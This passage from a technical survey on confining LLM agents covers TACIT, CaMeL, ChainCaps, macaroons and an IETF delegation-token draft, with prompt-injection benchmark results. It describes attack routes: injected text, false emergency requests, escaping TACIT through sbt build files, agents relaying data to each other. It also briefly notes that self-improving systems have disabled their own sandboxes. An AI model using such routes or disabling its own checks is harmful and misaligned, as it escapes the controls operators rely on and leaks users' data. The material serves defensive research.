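In the remaining 11 trials, the user's own request was malicious. Five requests asked outright for secrets, and six gave a false reason, such as an administrator's emergency. Two models each ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the wrapper and once with the secrets as ordinary text. Any secret content in the agent's output counted as a leak.

| | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
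|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injected text | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious request | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5, injected text | 0 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious request | 0 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Without the wrapper, 98.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's trials and 91.6% of MiniMax M2.5's had no leaks. These percentages overstate how safe the unprotected agents were, because most trials used injections that rarely worked on either model. The 11 malicious requests are more informative, since MiniMax M2.5 revealed secrets in most of them without the wrapper and in none with it.

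Eleven requests is a small sample, and TACIT's designers wrote the attacks themselves, so the trials mainly show that the implementation had no obvious gap. A harder test would use attackers who knew the compiler well and searched it for mistakes, as researchers did with SES. The rule about pure functions is the best reason to expect no leaks, since it applies whatever the model does.

Agents also completed more of the legitimate tasks with the wrapper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues caution that the large difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may come from the setup, because the model often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

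### How well agents work in Scala

Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo, the set of tasks with injected text used to test SecureClaw. In their version, functions that read emails, files or messages return classified values, so most injected text never reaches the agent's model. They compared their results with published figures for CaMeL, using the same two models.

| Ordinary tasks completed | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
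|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

One attack in 1,926 succeeded against TACIT, and one succeeded against CaMeL. In TACIT's case, a false hotel review recommended another hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

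Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' completion rates comparable, which is fair for banking. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 29 percentage points fewer workspace tasks and 21 points fewer Slack tasks. TACIT hides message contents from the agent, which probably accounts for some of the gap, since many office tasks depend on those contents.

Two other benchmarks measured whether writing Scala makes an agent perform worse when nobody is attacking it. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real software problems to fix.

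| Tasks solved | Ordinary tool calls | TACIT |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| Airline, MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| Airline, DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Shop, gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Shop, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| Shop, DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The customer service agents did slightly better with TACIT in every case. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to clearer data types and useful compiler error messages. The software agent solved about five fewer problems out of 300, perhaps because such work relies heavily on shell commands, which are awkward to express through TACIT's library.

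The models rarely had trouble with the language. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and the task, and those that did needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Many errors were unrelated to security. For example, agents writing about prices often left dollar signs unescaped, and Scala can treat a dollar sign in text as the start of a variable name.

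Newer, stronger models have since replaced all the models in these tests. They probably write Scala with fewer errors and resist more injections without the wrapper, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the wrapper would help today. A stronger model under an attacker's influence would also be better at finding compiler bugs, and none of these tests measured that ability.

TACIT's shared library is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and shop each needed a few hundred more to describe their tools. An operator setting up TACIT also has to turn off the agent's built-in tools for files, shell commands and web access, because the agent could otherwise use them to bypass TACIT.

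### What well-typed code can still do

Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass every check and still do the wrong thing. An agent might book the wrong flight with a function it is allowed to use, or delete a file in a folder it is allowed to change. Text in unclassified files can also still influence the agent, and TACIT only ensures that the resulting program stays within the agent's access.

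Timing is another gap, as it was for Miller's confined calculator, because a pure function can take longer for some secrets than for others.

External commands are a more practical problem, because Scala's types don't apply to other software. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and running TACIT inside a sandbox. One command they suggest is `sbt`, which builds Scala projects. But `sbt` runs whatever code is in a project's build file, and a coding agent can usually edit that file. The agent could write a forbidden program into the build file and run it with `sbt`. Any command that runs code from the project gives the agent all of that command's authority, so the sandbox is essential.

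Safety also depends on the compiler being correct. Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the core of capture checking is sound, but safe mode as a whole doesn't yet have such a proof. According to an earlier version of its documentation (lampepfl's *TACIT*), TACIT at first enforced safe mode by searching programs for forbidden patterns, which has the same weakness as ADsafe's list of dangerous names. Later versions can also use the compiler's own safe mode. VirtusLab's *Safe Scala* says this mode is available only in nightly builds, the compiler's experimental daily versions, and recommends a sandbox as a second layer of protection.

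### Other ways to restrict an agent's code

CaMeL also runs programs that a model writes, but it tracks data instead of code, with an interpreter that labels each value and checks the labels as the program runs. To make this manageable, CaMeL accepts only a subset of Python in which programs can't define their own functions. TACIT's agents can use most of Scala, because the compiler checks each function against its declared type without tracing the whole program. Odersky and colleagues add that CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as text, whereas TACIT's classified values never enter it.

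*LACUNA* and *Language-Based Agent Control* put the model's code inside a larger typed program. In *LACUNA* (2026), a Scala programmer leaves a gap in the program, specifies the type of value it needs and describes the task in words. The model fills the gap while the program runs, using any variables in scope there. The programmer grants access by choosing where to put the gap, much as a closure's position determines what it can use. If the code doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with a limit of three attempts in total in the paper's example.

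*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses Haskell, where a function's type must show any effect on the outside world. If the model's code must be a whole number for a calculator to use it, that code can't run a shell command, because doing so would change its type. In another example, the agent works with a list of academic references through three operations, which accept only entries of a special type that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The model can't add an invented reference because it can't make a value of that type. This works like sealing, where a box's origin guarantees something about its contents.

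A program can also help if the model writes it before reading anything untrusted. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) proposes this for agents that use websites. An interpreter would run the finished program with a fixed set of tools, and the program could call a model to classify or summarise text along the way. Suppose an agent has to approve a software change if it is valid. A malicious comment in the change could make the model wrongly answer "valid", and the agent would then approve the change. But the comment couldn't add a step that emails out the source code, because the program was already written. The paper is a proposal, and its counts come from tasks that people annotated by hand, not from running agents.

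Neither fixed tools nor capture sets control the order in which an agent acts. An agent with permission to run tests and publish software could publish before testing. *ETAS* (2026) presents a language whose compiler summarises the operations a program may request and compares them with rules on which operations are allowed and in what order. Where the compiler can't tell which path a program will take, a monitor checks the rules while the program runs. ETAS enforced its rules without a mismatch in its compiler tests and in coding scenarios written for it. These results show that the compiler works as designed, but they don't measure resistance to attackers.

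*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes furthest in proving such properties. It defines a small language in which programs can query a model, run the code it returns and label data by who may see it. The main theorem is roughly that secret data can't change the probability of anything an outsider sees, although it may affect whether the program finishes. This holds for every program in the language, including agents and the code that the model writes as they run. The Lean proof system checked the theorem for the interpreter that calls the model.

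*L3M* (2026) points out that this proof treats tools as part of the program, whereas a real agent's tools act on systems outside it. L3M is a harness for agents that extend and improve themselves. Such agents may change the code that restricts them, and earlier self-improving systems have disabled their own sandboxes. L3M limits an injected instruction to the access the agent already has. It also states how far each kind of action can be undone and proves this where possible, as it does for file edits it has recorded. Some of these proofs assume that Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, behaves as expected.

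## Passing access between agents and combining tools

In the designs described so far, a compiler or a harness's table protects each reference, but only inside one system. Many agents also hand parts of a job to other agents, which may run on another company's machines. The protection then has to be built into the access they pass along.

### References that cross machines

E already had to solve this problem, because Miller intended it for programs spread over several machines, some of them possibly malicious. E can write a reference to a remote object as a string. The string contains a fingerprint of the host machine's public key and a long random number that stands for the object. To use it, a program does two things:

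1. It opens an encrypted connection to the host and checks that the host holds the private key matching the fingerprint. An impostor at the same network address fails this check.
2. It sends the random number, which the host looks up in a table to find the object. The number is too long for anyone to guess.

Endo also lets programs send messages to remote objects, through a protocol called CapTP (Capability Transfer Protocol).

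The host's table resembles the one a harness keeps for tool handles, but a tool handle works only for the agent whose table contains it. E's string works for anyone who has it, so a harness should hold the string and give the model only a handle.

Cryptography also can't stop the owner of a machine from reading the references stored on it. If an untrusted machine hosts ten objects, an analyst has to treat them as one object holding all their references.

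### Tokens that any holder can narrow

A programmer can attenuate a remote reference with a caretaker, but every message must then pass through the machine running the caretaker. If the remote service issues a weaker credential instead, messages can go directly to the service, but each new credential requires contacting it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can weaken without contacting anyone.

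A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature is computed with HMAC, a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work back from the code to the key. Each time a holder adds a caveat, the old signature becomes the key for computing the new one.

Suppose a user wants an agent to work on one report in a storage service, and the agent wants a sub-agent to read it. The service has a secret key, `K`, for this user's macaroon:

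```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 17")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "file = q3-report")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
```

1. The service creates the macaroon "token 17" and gives it to the user with the signature `s0`. It permits everything the user may do.
2. The user adds the caveat "file = q3-report", computes `s1`, and sends the agent the new macaroon without `s0`.
3. The agent adds "operation = read", computes `s2`, and sends the result to the sub-agent without `s1`.

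When the sub-agent asks to read the report, the service starts from `K`, repeats the three calculations, and compares the result with `s2`. It then checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

Suppose the sub-agent wants to write to the report. It would need `s1` to remove the last caveat or change "read" to "write", but it never received `s1` and can't calculate it from `s2`. It can add the caveat "operation = write" and compute a valid signature, but the service requires every caveat to hold. No request is both a read and a write, so the resulting macaroon wouldn't authorize any request.

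A caveat can also require proof from another service. This lets someone cancel access, as a caretaker's gate does, without routing every message through a wrapper. Suppose the agent wants the sub-agent's access to last only while a job-tracking service lists the job as active:

1. The agent invents a new key, `R`. It encrypts `R` and the condition "job 5 is active" so that only the job-tracking service can read them. It also encrypts `R` under the macaroon's current signature, and puts both encrypted texts in a caveat.
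2. The sub-agent sends the first text to the job-tracking service. If the job is active, the service uses `R` to make a second macaroon, which might expire after a minute.
3. The sub-agent sends both macaroons to the storage service. That service can recompute every signature in the chain, so it can decrypt `R` and check the second macaroon.

The storage service doesn't need any arrangement with the job-tracking service. Before sending a request, the sub-agent's software ties the second macaroon to the first, so a fraudulent site that receives both can't reuse the second with a macaroon of its own.

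*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines what macaroons should guarantee and analyses several constructions. According to Birgisson and colleagues, it includes full security proofs for three of them and shows that the encryption used in macaroon caveats must also detect tampering.

Macaroons have two drawbacks for agents. Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires `K`, and anyone with `K` could create a macaroon without the caveats. A plain macaroon also works for anyone who has a copy, like E's string. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post by the hosting company Fly.io, says that "practically nobody uses them", although Fly.io replaced its overly powerful access tokens with macaroons.

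### A proposed standard for agents

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that work across organisations. It is a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, and builds on OAuth, the standard for letting one online service access a user's account on another. OAuth already lets the holder of a token exchange it for a narrower one, but the holder has to contact the server that issues tokens each time.

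In Niyikiza's design, each token lists tools and the permitted values for their arguments. It also contains its holder's public key, and the holder signs any child token with the matching private key. The draft gives this example of a parent and child:

| | Agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | `read_file`, `search_index` | `read_file` |
| Permitted files | Q3 report, Q4 report | Q3 report |
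| Lifetime | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Position in the chain | 0, with a maximum of 3 | 1, with a maximum of 3 |

A child token may contain only tools that its parent contains, with restrictions at least as strict. It can't expire later than its parent or raise the maximum length of the chain. It also includes a hash of its parent. Without the hash, an agent that held similar tokens for two tasks could present a child made for one task as part of the other.

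If a token restricts any argument of a tool, each call must supply exactly the arguments the token names, so a child token can't drop or add arguments. If the parent token permits only listed values, the child may list fewer of them. It can't permit "anything except the Q4 report", because that would allow files that aren't on the parent's list.

The sub-agent sends its call to an enforcement point, a program in front of the tool, along with the whole chain of tokens. The enforcement point then does the following:

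1. It checks that a trusted issuer signed the first token.
2. For each later token, it checks the signature against the public key in the parent, then checks the hash, expiry time and position.
3. It compares each child's tools and restrictions with its parent's, and rejects the chain if any child is broader.
4. It checks the call against the last token. This covers the actual argument values, which common agent frameworks don't check by default.
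5. It checks a proof of possession, a short message signed with the last holder's private key that names the tool, the arguments and the time.

The enforcement point can verify a token using only the issuer's public key, without contacting the issuer. Whoever presents the token must also prove possession of a private key, because agents' tokens pass through model conversations, tool results and messages, where other components can see them. A copied token is useless without that key, which the harness can keep away from the model.

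An attacker who copies the signed proof could still repeat the same call for about a minute under the recommended settings. The draft therefore requires the enforcement point to record which proofs it has accepted for payments, deletions and other calls with side effects.

A macaroon keeps every caveat, and the service checks them all against each request. Niyikiza's enforcement point checks the request only against the last token, so it relies on the comparisons in step 3 to enforce earlier holders' restrictions. An error in those comparison rules could let a child token gain access that its parent lacked. Niyikiza calls this part of the design new and says its formal verification is unfinished. An automated search of cases with up to eight restrictions and eight values found no counterexample.

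### What the draft leaves open

The draft lists several threats it doesn't address:

- A malicious issuer, or one whose key an attacker has stolen, can create a token for anything.
- A faulty enforcement point can skip the checks.
- A thief with an agent's private key can use that agent's tokens until they expire.
- An attacker who extracts a model's instructions or other internal information may be able to predict or manipulate what the agent does.
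- An agent can misuse the calls it is allowed to make, repeat them too often, or make them in a harmful order.

The last of these includes the confused deputy. Niyikiza says that tokens prevent an attacker from steering an agent beyond what its token permits, but that an agent whose token covers several resources can still use the wrong one. An attacker can also exploit narrowing. Suppose a planning agent may pay any of 20 suppliers, and injected text persuades it to give a sub-agent a token for paying only one of them, which the attacker controls. Every check would pass, because the child token is narrower than its parent.

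The checks also apply to each token separately. An agent with a limit of $100 per payment can give ten sub-agents tokens with the same limit, and together they can spend $1,000 by making one payment each. Joe-E's `Purse` doesn't have this problem, because coins moved into a new purse leave the old one. With tokens, some service has to keep a running total of the payments to limit what the agents spend together.

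Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the draft's scope and recommends short token lifetimes instead. A related draft from September, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), is intended to converge with Niyikiza's. It lets a token refer to a published list of revoked tokens. Enforcement points can keep a copy of the list, but they may accept a revoked token until they fetch the next update.

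Neil Madden raised another difficulty on the OAuth group's mailing list in June. Adding a caveat to a macaroon replaces the old signature, so the recipient never sees the stronger credential. In Niki Niyikiza's design, the sub-agent must present the whole chain, so it holds a copy of every parent token, all still valid. Niyikiza (2026) replied that the sub-agent can't use those tokens without the parents' private keys, but acknowledged that the design lacks the protection macaroons get from replacing signatures. Niyikiza accepted this so that enforcement points in other organisations could check tokens without sharing a secret.

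The draft is far from being a standard. Niyikiza submitted it as an individual, and its latest known version, 01, dates from 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December unless replaced. It also has many competitors. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), a participant counted 32 drafts about agents from the previous six months, seven of them on delegation. The group's chair said documents the group had already adopted would take priority.

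### When permitted steps produce a forbidden result

A token can limit an agent to three tools without preventing it from combining them harmfully. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing a summary for executives. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both, and emails the summary to a distribution list. It has permission for every call, but the salary data was for internal use only. The paper calls this "permission laundering", which can happen without an attacker. It cites earlier research that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agent applications.

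ChainCaps attaches a budget to each piece of data, which is the set of places the data may still go. When a tool combines data, the result may go only where all of its sources could go. The tool's manifest, a description written by the operator, can restrict the result further. For an output *y* that tool *t* makes from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the rule is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

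where *B* is a budget and Pass(*t*) is the limit in the manifest. The salary example might have these budgets:

```
B(salaries)     = { show to user, save in /hr }
B(web figures)  = { show to user, save in /hr, save in /public, email staff }
Pass(summarize) = { show to user, save in /hr, save in /public, email staff }

B(summary)      = { show to user, save in /hr }
```

The agent can show the summary to the user or save it in `/hr`. If it tries to email the summary to staff, ChainCaps blocks the call because "email staff" isn't in the budget. Translating or reformatting the summary doesn't change this, because an intersection can remove destinations but never add one. ChainCaps therefore lets data reach a destination only if every source of that data had the destination in its original budget. Jiang and colleagues call this non-amplification. The exception is a release that someone authorises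 with a signed, single-use token tied to that request and data.

A single label such as "secret" would be less precise, because two equally sensitive documents may have different permitted destinations. Distinguishing every combination of ten independent destinations would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labels, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

The rule is harder to apply once data enters a model's conversation, because nobody can tell which earlier text influenced the next email. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole conversation and narrows it whenever the model reads something. After the agent reads the salaries, ChainCaps blocks even an unrelated email to staff. It wrongly blocked 45% of difficult but legitimate cases, or 20% when it reset the budget between tasks. TACIT avoids the problem by keeping classified data out of the agent's conversation.

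### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues built ChainCaps as a proxy between an agent and its tools, so neither needs to change. They tested it with 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks, running each three times with each of five models.

| | Successful attacks without ChainCaps | Successful attacks with it | Legitimate tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
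| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

Every model completed all the legitimate tasks without ChainCaps. Newer models have since replaced these five, and the tasks deliberately focused on dangerous combinations, so the first column doesn't show how often agents leak data in ordinary work. An attack counted as successful if data reached a destination outside its budget, the same rule ChainCaps enforces. The results therefore show that the proxy enforces its budgets well, but not that the budgets match what an organisation wants.

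The remaining attacks mostly used routes that the proxy couldn't fully monitor. For example, an agent could write a script that ran later or pass data between shell commands. Sbt's build files create a similar gap in TACIT. Jiang and colleagues say that closing these gaps requires controls in the operating system or the network.

ChainCaps also depends heavily on its manifests. In a separate test, it blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written using a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the legitimate tasks failed. Joe-E's designers had the same difficulty with taming. The proxy typically added 0.13 milliseconds per call, so speed is not a concern.

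In another comparison, Jiang and colleagues replayed recorded runs through ChainCaps and through simplified versions of two other defences, Fides and PFI. With the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked the attack in 59.5% of runs. The simplified Fides, which gives each piece of data a single label, blocked it in 16.1%, and the simplified PFI, which isolates individual tool calls, blocked it in 10.1%. The comparison shows the advantage of tracking destinations, but the complete versions of Fides and PFI might do better.

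### Agents that can talk can share

Dividing a job among agents may not prevent dangerous combinations of tools if the agents can exchange messages. Suppose one agent, Reader, can read the salary file but can't send email, and another, Mailer, can send email but can't read files. Neither can leak the salaries alone, but Reader can send Mailer the figures, and Mailer can email them.

Proof of possession doesn't stop Mailer from getting the file's contents through Reader, because Reader never has to hand over its token or private key. Mailer asks a question, Reader makes a permitted call, and Reader passes on the answer. In Miller's terms, Mailer has no permission to read the file but has authority to obtain its contents. Bob was in a similar position when Alice copied his messages into the password file. The tool server would record only Reader's valid calls.

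Whoever grants access therefore has to consider everything a group of communicating agents could do together. Under the cautious assumption behind TA, the group is like the untrusted machine with ten objects. Giving Mailer one more tool can put every file Reader can open at greater risk, even if Reader's own access stays the same. Separate roles still help against mistakes and against an attacker who controls only one agent, but they don't reduce what the agents could do if both followed an attacker's instructions.

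Every grant that the harness narrows also narrows what the whole group can do, even if agents share their access. Sharing can't give the group access that no member had, although members may be able to do more by combining what they have. If Reader can open only one report, Mailer can't get a second one by asking Reader for it.

Revocation still works. If Reader reaches the file through a caretaker, switching off the caretaker also cuts off Mailer, just as it cut off Ted after Bob gave him access to Carol.

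The harness can also control which agents communicate. A harness that never introduces Reader to Mailer keeps their access separate, by Miller's connectivity rule. If they need to cooperate, the harness can connect them through a small program that forwards only certain data, as Cassie's channel forwarded only integers. For example, Reader might send Mailer only the words "report ready". Free text is much harder to control because it can carry both secrets and injected instructions.

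This separation fails if the agents can both write to the same place, such as a folder, calendar or shared memory. They can leave messages there for each other, much as JavaScript modules can communicate through an unfrozen `Array.prototype`. Whoever sets up the agents has to find these places, including ones on outside websites, and count them as connections.

Banning delegation would not solve the problem, because an agent can still make calls on another's behalf. A ban could even make things worse. Niyikiza warns that if a token's maximum chain length is too low for agents to create a narrower token, they may reuse a broader one.
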